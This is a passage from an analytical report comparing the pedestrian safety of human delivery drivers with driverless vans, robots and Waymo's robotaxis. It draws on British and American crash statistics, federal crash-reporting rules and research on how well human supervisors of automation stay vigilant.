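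Road workers in a closed lane rely on drivers to stay out of it, so a vehicle that enters the lane puts them in danger. Cones, temporary signs and a patrol car parked across the lanes are instructions from people that override the road layout on a vehicle's map. Even a delivery van that never uses a freeway will meet roadworks, police officers directing traffic and school crossing guards.

A human driver usually has several seconds to respond to such instructions, much longer than in the three crashes. At 105 km/h, a car travels about 290 m in 10 seconds, and warning signs often begin further back than that. An attentive person on board could have taken over and followed the instructions. A remote supervisor could also have helped if the ADS had slowed down and requested guidance early enough. But software that mistakes a closed lane for an open one would not request guidance, just as the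 van in Xi'an did not, and a supervisor responsible for many vehicles may not notice until a vehicle is already among the cones.

Waymo's cars entered closures repeatedly, so staff could also have acted after the first incursion by keeping the rest of the fleet off that stretch of road while they looked for the cause. Someone who learns of the error promptly and has the authority to stop the service can do this without quick reactions.

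## The safety record of human delivery drivers

Whether a driverless van or robot makes pedestrians safer depends partly on how often the driver it replaces would have hit someone. Official statistics seldom show directly how often delivery drivers hit pedestrians, because police often record the type of vehicle but not the purpose of the trip. British data come fairly close, since the government publishes the number of pedestrians hit by each type of vehicle and the miles each type covers.

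### Pedestrian casualties per mile in Great Britain

The Department for Transport's pedestrian factsheet, *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), covers police-reported collisions from 2020 to 2024. The department's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain, 2025* (2026) gives the miles each type of vehicle travelled in 2025. Dividing the average yearly pedestrian casualties from collisions with a single vehicle by these miles gives a rough casualty rate for each type.

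| Vehicle | Pedestrian deaths per billion miles | Pedestrian deaths and serious injuries per billion miles | All pedestrian casualties per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.6 | 7 | 21 |
| Car | 0.8 | 15 | 49 |
| Motorcycle, scooter or moped | 3.4 | 81 | 244 |
| Bicycle or e-bike | 0.5 | 40 | 118 |

The years don't match, and the pandemic reduced car and van traffic in 2020, so the true rates for cars and vans are probably a little higher, but the differences between vehicles are too large for this to explain. Per mile, motorcycles kill or seriously injure about 11 times as many pedestrians as vans. Motorcycles do 52% of their miles on minor roads, compared with 35% for vans, but even if all these casualties had happened on minor roads, the motorcycle rate would still be more than seven times the van rate. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2024),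 which counts deaths among all other road users per passenger mile, also puts motorcycles among the most dangerous vehicles, along with lorries.

Vans hit fewer pedestrians per mile than cars, but 2.6% of the pedestrians they hit die, compared with 1.6% for cars. The official van category includes builders' vans, pickups and ambulances as well as delivery vans. A parcel van that stops every few hundred metres in residential streets could hit many more pedestrians per mile than the average van.

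Figures for people who drive for work don't establish how safe delivery drivers are. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2025) says working drivers hit and killed 119 pedestrians in 2024, 29% of all pedestrian deaths, and seriously injured another 1,054. Van Fleet World reports 1,183 deaths and serious injuries for 2025, almost the same total. These figures include lorries and buses, and the police did not know the purpose of the journey for 57% of vehicles in 2024. The department has no mileage data for working drivers, so it can't calculate a casualty rate, and it expects to have missed some gig workers who use their own vehicles.

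### Vans and couriers in other countries

American figures for van crashes also don't include miles driven. IIHS's *Explosion of e-commerce calls for safety features that deliver* (2024) reports that light vans were in an average of 155,895 police-reported crashes a year from 2016 to 2021, of which 606 were fatal. Pedestrians were involved in 1% of light-van crashes but made up 12% of the deaths, according to Streetsblog USA's *The E-Commerce Explosion Is Making Roads More Dangerous* (2024).

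Most of the evidence on couriers who ride two-wheelers comes from surveys, which report the share of riders who have been hurt or had an accident, not the rate per mile. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a late 2021 survey of 1,650 food couriers in New York, in which about 22% said they had been injured at work. Those on e-bikes or mopeds were more than twice as likely to have been injured or assaulted as those in cars. *A decision tree model for traffic accident prediction among food delivery riders* found that 116 of 257 motorcycle couriers in Thailand (45%) had been in an accident. Many had slipped, which may have hurt nobody but the rider. Couriers who have worked longer have also had more time to crash, and surveys of current couriers leave out anyone too badly hurt to return to work.

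*Hospital-Based Injury Patterns Among Motorcycle Couriers and Pedestrians Struck by Courier-Operated Motorcycles* (Köker, Benli and colleagues, 2026) covers 366 pedestrians hit by couriers' motorcycles or mopeds and seen at nine hospitals in Istanbul and Ankara between March 2020 and June 2022. Most of the collisions happened at pedestrian crossings. A quarter of the patients had a fracture, and 29% needed surgery. Fractures were most common (45.5%) among those who fell after the impact, which fits the Swiss crash tests, where the fall was often worse than the first contact. The sample leaves out people who never went to one of these hospitals, and Köker and colleagues warn that it can't show how often couriers hit pedestrians.

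City crash totals can't be used to compare risk without the number of deliveries or miles. *Joint Infrastructure Planning and Order Assignment for On-Demand Food-Delivery Services* (2025) cites an official count for Shanghai of 325 crashes in the parcel and food delivery trades in the first half of 2019, with five deaths and 324 injuries. That count alone doesn't show whether those couriers crashed more often than other riders.

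### Deadlines, pay and distraction

On 16 October 2026, a man delivering goods in a minivan hit five people in a car park outside shops in Nantong, eastern China, killing one. According to the police notice in 界面新闻's *江苏警方通报：驾驶员因操作不当碰撞路人致1死4伤，已被公安机关依法控制* (2026), the 39-year-old driver had operated the vehicle improperly, and the police ruled out drink and drugs. The notice doesn't describe the error. If he pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, for example, that is a mistake an ADS would not make. But a single crash doesn't show how often such crashes happen, so the Nantong crash is no better evidence against human drivers in general than the Qingdao crash is against driverless vans.

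Delivery deadlines can encourage dangerous driving. Chinese food platforms penalise riders who deliver late, and time spent at red lights used to count against them, so many riders ran the lights, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026). A rider with 12 minutes to travel 3 km has to average 15 km/h, or 18 km/h while moving if two of those minutes are spent at red lights.

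In August 2026, three large platforms said they would stop counting time spent waiting at red lights toward delivery deadlines. Meituan's app now uses live traffic-light data and the rider's position and route to extend the deadline by the length of the wait. The company expects to cover more than a million riders by the end of the year. Because cities are joining on different dates, researchers could measure the effect of the deadline fairly directly by comparing crashes before and after each change.

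*Algorithm-Driven Delivery and Urban Traffic Externalities* (2026) examined crashes as China's dominant delivery platform gradually spread, comparing the change in places it had reached with the change in places it had not. Crashes increased significantly after the platform arrived. Part of the increase could come from having more couriers on the road, but the increase was larger where customers were less patient and riders more financially vulnerable, which suggests that pressure on riders also mattered.

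Paying by the delivery also rewards speed. *Compensation and crash incidence*, a study that combined American trucking companies' safety records with a 2018 pay survey, found evidence that piece-rate pay is unsafe. Lorry drivers do different work from couriers, so the size of the effect may differ. After New York introduced a minimum rate of $17.96 an hour before tips, couriers said they could ride more safely, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Workers Say New Minimum Wage Lets Them Ride Safely* (2024). These couriers benefit from the rule, so crash data would be stronger evidence.

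*Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries*, an economic model illustrated with data from a Chinese platform, concluded that governments should fine the platform rather than its drivers, as long as the fines aren't so high that they undermine the service. The argument seems even stronger for driverless fleets. An ADS isn't paid wages that it could lose, but the company both promises the delivery time and decides how cautiously its vehicles drive.

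Couriers use their phones to accept orders and find their way, often while moving. At 25 km/h, a rider who looks at a screen for two seconds travels 14 m. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, a review of the research, lists this distraction as a cause of accidents, along with darkness, bad weather and riding against the traffic to meet deadlines. *The Rising Burden of Motorcycle Crashes and Rider Injuries in Türkiye (2018–2025)* adds fatigue. It reports that couriers' accidents at work rose by 67% in 2021, but deliveries were also growing rapidly, so the risk per kilometre may have risen much less.

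Police in Great Britain recorded distraction for 6% of the vehicles in fatal or serious collisions with pedestrians, speeding for 8%, and going too fast for the conditions for 10%. These figures cover all types of vehicle and reflect officers' quick judgements. IIHS says that crash data underreport distraction, which is plausible because drivers are unlikely to admit to reading a message. A well-designed ADS should largely remove distraction and speeding. The most common factor was failure to look properly, which police recorded for 50% of the vehicles and 67% of the pedestrians. An ADS can monitor every direction at once, but it may still fail to detect a person, and pedestrians may still fail to look.

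### Reversing, blind spots and double parking

A van's shape limits what its driver can see. For example, if the driver's eyes are 1.9 m above the road and the front edge of the bonnet is 1.3 m high and 1.2 m ahead of them, a 0.9 m toddler standing within 0.8 m of the front of the van is hidden. If the rear doors have no windows, the driver can't see directly behind without a camera. A van reversing at 5 km/h travels about 2 m in the 1.5 seconds that a driver might take to react to a shout, enough to hit someone walking close behind it.

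The low sensors that a driverless van needs would also help a human driver, so they aren't a reason to remove the driver. A double-parked van blocks the view whether or not it has a driver.

### What a driver on the spot adds

A pedestrian at a crossing can make eye contact with a driver to check that the driver has seen them, and the driver can wave them across. A driver can also follow a police officer's gestures, or wind down the window and ask what the officer wants. Waymo vehicles have repeatedly driven into freeway closures, which suggests that an ADS still has trouble with temporary instructions of this kind.

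A driver who hits someone can stop, get out and look under the vehicle before moving it. The driver can then call an ambulance, give first aid and warn approaching traffic. In Nantong, the driver called the police. A remote supervisor could make the call but couldn't give first aid.

People don't always do these things. A courier reading a phone makes no eye contact, and the Nissan driver in the San Francisco crash fled after hitting the woman. A vehicle that always stayed put after a suspected impact would be more reliable than some drivers, but the operating company would still have to send someone to give physical help, or rely on passers-by.

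### The drivers' own risk

Automation would also remove the risk to the driver, which is large for couriers on two wheels. In Great Britain, 63 working drivers and riders died in 2024 and 1,579 suffered serious injuries, according to the Department for Transport. Brake's *UK road safety*, a page from a road safety charity, gives rates for all road users per billion miles travelled:

| Person at risk | Deaths per billion miles | Serious injuries per billion miles |
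|---|---|---|
| Van occupant | 1 | 10 |
| Cyclist | 22 | 1,173 |
| Motorcyclist | 128 | 1,891 |

For every pedestrian killed in a collision with a motorcycle, nearly 40 motorcyclists die. The motorcycle figures include fast leisure rides on country roads, so a city courier probably has a lower risk of death per mile. Even so, replacing scooters would probably save more riders than pedestrians. This benefit depends on the courier leaving the road, which did not happen at the Foshan outlet.

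A company could therefore reduce total casualties even if its driverless vehicles hit more pedestrians than the scooters had, because fewer couriers would be hurt. Casualty figures need to count pedestrians and couriers separately to show whether this has happened.

### Which human driver to compare with

Whether a driverless van looks safe depends on which human drivers it is compared with. On the British figures, a fleet that hit 40 pedestrians per billion miles would be hitting them at about a sixth of the motorcycle rate and 19% below the car rate, but at nearly twice the van rate. A company that compared its vans with average car drivers, as robotaxi companies often do, could report an improvement even though human van drivers hit fewer pedestrians per mile.

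The average driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes drunk, speeding and inexperienced drivers. A delivery company could hire a sober, trained professional and set a realistic schedule. There is no good per-mile rate for such drivers, and delivery jobs vary widely. In a survey of nearly 10,000 workers described by Harvard Kennedy School, delivery drivers earned an average of $19 an hour at Amazon, $25 at FedEx and $35 at UPS. If pay affects crashes, as the trucking study suggests, drivers at these firms may not be equally safe.

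A driver with automatic emergency braking is an even stricter benchmark. IIHS estimates that this technology reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% and could prevent 200 light-van crashes with pedestrians a year in the United States, where few vans have it. A driverless fleet that hit 20% fewer pedestrians than today's van drivers would therefore do worse than the same drivers with emergency braking. The 27% reduction may not hold for tall vans or at night, but a company choosing a new van should compare the driverless model with a new van that has a driver and emergency braking, not an old one without it.

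The benchmark will also change. The UK government's *Road Safety Strategy* aims to reduce the number of children killed or seriously injured on British roads by 70% from 2022–2024 levels by 2035. If Britain gets close to that target, a driverless vehicle that matches today's drivers will be well below standard by then.

Casualty rates per mile can mislead when the old and new vehicles carry different loads. If one driverless van trip replaces two trips by electric three-wheeler, the van could hit twice as many pedestrians per mile without hitting more people per parcel. Per-mile rates can also understate the risk of sidewalk robots relative to couriers on e-bikes, because a robot usually makes one delivery at a time while a courier may carry several meals. Casualties per delivery, with separate figures for pedestrians, are a better measure for such fleets.

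Even with the right measure, nobody can yet tell whether Starship's robots are safer for pedestrians than couriers on bicycles, because the numbers are too small and an unknown share of robot injuries is missing from the record. At the British rate for bicycles and e-bikes, Starship's 22 million km would produce one or two police-reported pedestrian casualties. The public record contains at least one, Perez's injury in Tempe.

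## Crash rates of driverless fleets and whether they apply to delivery

One driverless fleet, Waymo's, has covered enough distance for a useful comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo runs mainly a taxi service, so these figures apply to delivery only to the extent that delivery vehicles and their work are similar.

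### How Waymo arrives at 93%

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and counts every crash in which someone alleges an injury. For the human benchmark, it divides police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties by the miles those vehicles drove, leaving out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights each district's human crash rate by how much its own cars drive there. It also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

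| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

Waymo lists the cyclist and pedestrian counts directly. The other two rows follow from the percentages and differences it publishes.

The pedestrian result is therefore based on seven crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over the same distance is 2.8 to 14.4 crashes. Even 14.4 would be 84% below the benchmark, so chance can't explain the difference. Three months earlier, Waymo had recorded six such crashes over 220.6 million miles, against an expected 81.

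The correction for unreported crashes doesn't explain the difference either. Without that correction, the expected number of crashes falls from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's actual total of seven is still 89% lower.

Location matters more. Waymo's seven crashes amount to 26 per billion miles, against 343 for the benchmark. In Britain, police-reported pedestrian casualties were 49 per billion miles for cars and 21 for vans. So a Waymo car in an American city injures pedestrians slightly more often per mile than an average British van, though the British mileage includes motorways and the casualty figures leave out unreported injuries. An operating company in Britain could not use Waymo's result to claim a 93% reduction.

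### A check by the insurers' institute

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for IIHS. Companies had filed 1,692 federal reports on crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads or under manual control, and events that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier touching a car. They read the companies' descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

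A total of 159 crashes were classed as reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

For injury crashes alone, the two methods give almost the same overall reduction but disagree about the cities:

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Reduction, Teoh and colleagues | Reduction, Waymo |
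|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 76% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 77% | 65% |
| All areas studied | 1.49 | 3.77 | 81% | 82% |

The San Francisco benchmarks differ by a factor of five. Unreported crashes explain only part of the gap, because removing them from Waymo's figure still leaves about 4.6. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland and the suburbs, whereas Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive. Waymo's choice fits its service better, but the gap shows how much the choice of benchmark can help or hurt a company's results. The reduction in San Francisco is large with either benchmark.

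The IIHS study is too small to confirm Waymo's result for pedestrians. It includes one reportable Waymo crash with a pedestrian, where the human rate would have produced about four. The ratio is 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 1.69, so the data are consistent with a rate anywhere from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. The study also includes three Waymo crashes with cyclists, against an expected 2.5. Waymo's own later count for cyclists covers a longer distance and is much more favourable, but no independent group has repeated it over that distance.

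The judgement about what people would report also affects the 68% reduction. Federal reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers had classed as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of those they had rejected. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, about 83 had police involvement, compared with the 64 in the study, and the reduction would be about 59%, which is still large. Police may attend a minor crash because a driverless car is blocking the road, so 59% may understate the reduction.

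### Crash types and misleading reports

Crash rates per mile can be compared only for companies that publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage and so can include every company that files federal reports. Jang used a language model to sort the incident descriptions by crash type, and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

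Under every definition tested, two types of crash made up a much smaller share of crashes for automated vehicles than for human drivers: those in which one vehicle turns across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share) and single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). These shares don't measure how often the vehicles crash, so a company with a bad overall record could show the same pattern.

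Jang also found that tow records overstate the severity of automated vehicles' crashes. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies collect a vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, serious reversing crashes appeared to be ten times as common among automated vehicles as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes qualified as serious. Delivery vans often reverse, so counting every tow could greatly overstate their risk of serious crashes.

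The companies' descriptions also omit details. Of the reports that named a police agency in a separate field, 46% had a description that didn't mention the police and made the crash look too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of description, which is another reason to treat their 68% as approximate.

### Objections and replies

Some critics, including Streetsblog USA in *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), accept that Waymo is safer than the average driver but consider that standard too low. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a fleet safe. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on existing traffic.

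Insurance claims provide a somewhat stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study in which Waymo vehicles drove 25.3 million miles, resulting in nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. The injury claim rate was 92% below that of all human-driven vehicles and 90% below that of recent models, many of which have modern driver assistance. Waymo's advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones.

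Two claims are still a small number to base an insurance price on. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently.

Quartz lists other objections: the cars use only mapped urban roads, there have been few severe crashes to study, and much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The IIHS study partly addresses the last objection, since independent researchers chose the method and classified the crashes, but they had to use Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions.

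Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles instead of "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. Such data is the right basis for estimating a crash rate, but a single crash can expose a fault in every vehicle that runs the same software, as happened when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The fleet's earlier record would not have revealed that fault.

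Cheap driverless trips might also add traffic. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its benefit. That figure understates the margin for the trips it replaces. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced to cause as many injury crashes. For a delivery fleet with a smaller safety advantage, a much smaller increase would cancel the benefit. If its vans hit 20% fewer pedestrians per mile than the drivers they replaced, a 25% increase in mileage would be enough.

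### Why deaths are hard to judge

Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful result. The distance needed follows from the human rate. If a fleet kills pedestrians at rate r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without killing one is

P = e^(−rn)

A fleet with no crashes must drive at least 3/r miles, where r is the number of crashes per mile for human drivers, to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than they are. Over that distance, a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have a 5% chance or less of having no crashes.

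TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) reports 6,529 American pedestrian deaths in 2025. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts all road deaths at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.33 trillion miles of driving. The pedestrian death rate is therefore 1.96 per billion miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show a lower rate. The requirement rises as human driving gets safer. It was about 1.4 billion miles based on the 7,080 deaths in 2024 reported in NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety*.

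Waymo had driven less than a fifth of that distance by June 2026. A fleet that killed pedestrians at the average American rate would still have a 59% chance of driving 271 million miles without a pedestrian death, so a clean record over those miles would be weak evidence of safety.

Even a very safe fleet could fail this test by chance. A fleet that killed pedestrians at a fifth of the rate of human drivers would have only a 55% chance of driving 1.5 billion miles without killing one. If it did kill one, it would need about 2.4 billion miles in total to show the same thing.

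The calculation uses a national average that includes freeways and country roads. If drivers in a city killed pedestrians twice as often per mile, half the distance would be enough. For delivery vans in Britain, where human van drivers kill about 0.6 pedestrians per billion miles, the distance needed would be 5 billion miles.

China's vans could reach that mileage soonest. If each of the roughly 55,000 vans drove 50 km a day, 300 days a year, together they would cover about 510 million miles annually, nearly twice Waymo's cumulative total. But several companies with different software would have driven those miles, so a good combined record could hide one fleet's bad record.

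Until driverless fleets have driven far enough to compare death rates, serious injuries are the best substitute. Waymo's record of three, against an expected 58, is encouraging. But serious injuries are a good guide to deaths only if a serious crash is no more likely to be fatal with an automated vehicle than with a human driver. That could be false if an automated car drives on with someone underneath.

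### From robotaxis to delivery vehicles

Waymo's figures apply most directly to its own cars when they carry meals, since these use the same software and sensors at the same speeds in the same cities. Applying the figures to another company's van requires evidence that its software is similar. Cruise's robotaxis also drove in San Francisco, and they had 38 possibly reportable driverless crashes in 2023 before the company stopped running them in October. At Waymo's rate that year, it would take almost 22 million miles to have 38 crashes, more than twice the distance Waymo's driverless cars covered in 2023. The IIHS comparison doesn't include Cruise's mileage, but it seems unlikely that Cruise drove that far. The two companies may therefore have had very different crash rates while doing the same work in the same city.

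Even one company's record may not carry over to a new city. In the paper on pricing, Jang treats this as a problem of credibility, the insurer's term for how much weight to give a risk's own history. In its simplest form, the estimate is

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × group average

where Z runs from 0 to 1 and grows with experience. Using 648 crashes and 116 million miles, Jang found weights of only 0.12 to 0.46 for the four cities where Waymo then operated. For a delivery company with no record, Z is 0, and a group average made up of Waymo's robotaxis would be a poor substitute. Jang also treats each software release as a possible change in risk, so old miles may say little about what a vehicle will do after an update.

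Teoh and colleagues left out 88 of 977 incidents because they happened off public roads, in places such as parking garages and hotel driveways. This made the comparison with police data fair, since those data usually exclude such places. But the exclusion removes much of what matters for delivery, because a van may start in a depot yard and finish in a shop's car park. A sidewalk robot spends most of its trip on pavements, where the mileage of human-driven cars is no benchmark.

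Nearly half of Waymo's reportable driverless crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, so its record includes a lot of the driving that a slow delivery van would do. A van that never exceeds that speed should injure a pedestrian less severely than a car on a faster road. However, drivers stuck behind it could be more likely to overtake near a crossing than drivers behind a robotaxi that keeps up with traffic.

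The kerb is probably the largest difference. Suppose that a vehicle injures a pedestrians per mile of driving and b per stop, and that it makes s stops per mile. Its total rate per mile is

c = a + bs

Waymo's record gives c only for vehicles that stop as often as a robotaxi. The table compares a robotaxi that stops twice in five miles (s = 0.4) with a parcel van that stops five times a mile (s = 5), assuming a and b are the same for both. It starts from Waymo's 26 pedestrian injury crashes per billion miles and varies the share that happens at stops, which Waymo's totals don't show.

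| Share of the robotaxi's pedestrian crashes that happen at stops | Parcel van's crashes per billion miles |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 55 |
| 50% | About 174 |

With the same software as the robotaxi, the van could hit pedestrians two to seven times as often per mile. But the van in Foshan runs 3 km to a single parcel station, so it makes about as many stops per mile as the robotaxi and would hit pedestrians at about the same rate.

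These crash figures leave out some of the harm that stopped vehicles cause. Waymo counts only crashes that involve contact with its car, and excludes cars that are legally parked, because police data treat other vehicles the same way. If a van double-parks and another driver hits a child who steps out from behind it, this kind of comparison doesn't count the crash against the van. A delivery fleet that stops all day could therefore cause many such injuries and still report a low crash rate.

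Waymo's crash rate reflects its choice of streets, its checks on new software and its staff as well as the automated driving system. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it could expand safely, so its record can't show how the cars would do without that assistance. A delivery company could buy equally good software and still have a different crash rate if it cut maintenance or gave each remote supervisor three times as many vehicles. Nor can we assume that all firms follow the same standards. The Qingdao operating company, for example, put a van on city streets without the insurance the city required.

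### An empty vehicle

Empty vehicles have fewer injury crashes because nobody inside them can be hurt. About half of Waymo's cars in the reportable crashes were empty. In Jang's comparison of crash types, someone was injured in 14% of driverless crashes with an empty vehicle, 44% of those with an occupied one, and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Removing the empty vehicles closed about 42% of the gap between automated and human driving. Empty trips may also differ in route and time of day, so the lack of occupants may not explain all of that 42%.

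Driverless delivery vans have no people inside, so Jang's figures suggest that a company using them could report injuries in about two-thirds fewer crashes without reducing crashes or pedestrian injuries. Waymo's count of pedestrian injuries largely avoids this problem because pedestrians are outside the car.

A similar problem affects Waymo's second measure, which counts crashes in which an airbag goes off. Waymo uses it partly because it doesn't depend on whether anyone is in the car. But a van without seats needs no airbags, so the measure would include its crashes only if another vehicle's airbags went off, and would miss any crash involving only the van and a pedestrian.

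A van with no one inside can have a lower, softer front and can brake as hard as its tyres allow without throwing anyone forward, although this may surprise the driver behind. Its software can also be set to hit a wall rather than a person. These benefits do not appear in Waymo's record, because its cars have to protect passengers. But an empty van also has no passenger to notice a bump, call for help or tell the company that the van has hit someone.

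### What delivery fleets would need to publish

Calculating a crash rate requires a count of crashes and a matching measure of exposure, such as miles, hours or deliveries. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but other companies do not, so it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash. A fleet size, such as the Chinese count of 55,000 vans, is not enough, because one van may drive ten times as far as another. Serve's average of 792 robots at work each day is more useful, but it doesn't show how far they went or how many people they passed.

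Starship's 22 million km is a proper measure of exposure, but a small one. A robot fleet would need to travel about 41 million km without injuring a pedestrian to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher than the British bicycle and e-bike rate of 118 pedestrian casualties per billion miles. With one injury, it would need about 65 million km. Starship has had at least one, Perez's in Tempe, so it would have to reach roughly three times its present distance without another.

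A growing fleet could realistically reach that mileage, which is far less than the billions of miles needed to assess deaths. The comparison would work only if the company recorded injuries as fully as the British police do, including those to people who fell without being touched. Injuries per delivery and per road crossing would be useful second measures, because a robot that waits a long time among pedestrians covers little distance.

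### What federal crash reports cover

The main American source of crash data on automated vehicles is NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies the duty to report to "identified manufacturers and operators", so a company has to report only if the order names it. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* specifies that these are makers of motor vehicles and their equipment, and operators of motor vehicles.

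The order applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, so a company must still report a crash if the system switched off just before impact. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, the crash must be on a publicly accessible road, and the triggers include a death, a trip to hospital and an airbag deployment. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* also lists crashes that involve a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Companies must report the most serious cases within five days. Those with full automated driving systems must also report certain property-damage crashes by the 15th of the following month, according to Truck Driver News' *Automated Vehicles Face New Crash Reporting Review*.

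| Machine | Federal crash reports |
|---|---|
| Waymo car carrying a meal | Yes |
| Driverless van on public roads | Yes, if the order names the company |
| DoorDash's Dot | Unclear, because it uses roads, bike lanes and pavements |
| Sidewalk robot | Probably not |

The last two rows depend on what counts as a motor vehicle. Federal law defines it as a vehicle made primarily for public streets, roads and highways, which seems to exclude a robot built for pavements. If so, Perez's injury would not lead to a federal report, although the same injury would if a Waymo car had knocked someone over at that car park exit.

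The order was due to expire in April 2026. In May, NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for three more years. AAMVA, which represents the officials who run vehicle registration and driver licensing, supported the extension. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential. The federal file that Jang used includes crashes up to August 2026, so companies were still reporting that summer.

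The biggest omission is mileage, which no federal rule requires companies to report. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report it every month by place, with separate totals for driverless and supervised operation. They also want NHTSA to adopt the injury scale that police use, and to stop companies from blacking out whole crash descriptions. The reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that hurt three pedestrians could look the same as a crash that hurt only one.

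Researchers also can't use the file to find out whether a remote supervisor was involved in a crash, or whether fleets with more supervisors have fewer crashes. It has a single category for remote staff, whether they were steering or only giving advice, and companies use the category differently. Cruise listed its driverless cars as having a remote operator, while Waymo listed its own as having none, although it also uses remote assistance.

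## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Federal crash reports can't show how well remote supervisors catch a vehicle's mistakes, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Many test for a problem that *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described in industrial plants and aircraft. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then keeps the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may perform almost like a beginner after taking over. The job is also harder than in normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

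The operator also loses touch with the current situation. People who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but a remote supervisor whose screen switches to a van in trouble may have a second or two. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on operator training. For a delivery company, that spending could reduce the labour savings it bought the vans to achieve.

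### Attention over time

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for a rare event "vigilance". Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on partly automated driving, reports that most of the decline in vigilance occurs in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% drop in target detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

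Attention seems to decline faster when people supervise a car than when they drive one. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises a study of four production cars in which vigilance fell further with partial automation on than in manual driving, by an amount that varied between models. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people on their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and drifted into sleep more often when they supervised than when they drove. In *Mind the road*, response times to hazards rose slightly over time under automation and stayed fairly steady in manual driving, but did not differ significantly overall.

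*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that lapses similar to those in laboratory experiments occur in realistic driving, surveillance and military monitoring. Some critics attribute the decline in vigilance to the dull tasks that researchers set in the laboratory. Even if they are right, a delivery company would still have reason for concern, since watching screens for a living is dull in much the same way.

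In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, which included pedestrian hazards, most drivers responded early when they drove themselves but tended to wait and react when they supervised. That delay matters because a person on board near the school in Santa Monica might have helped by slowing down before the child ran out.

### Taking over

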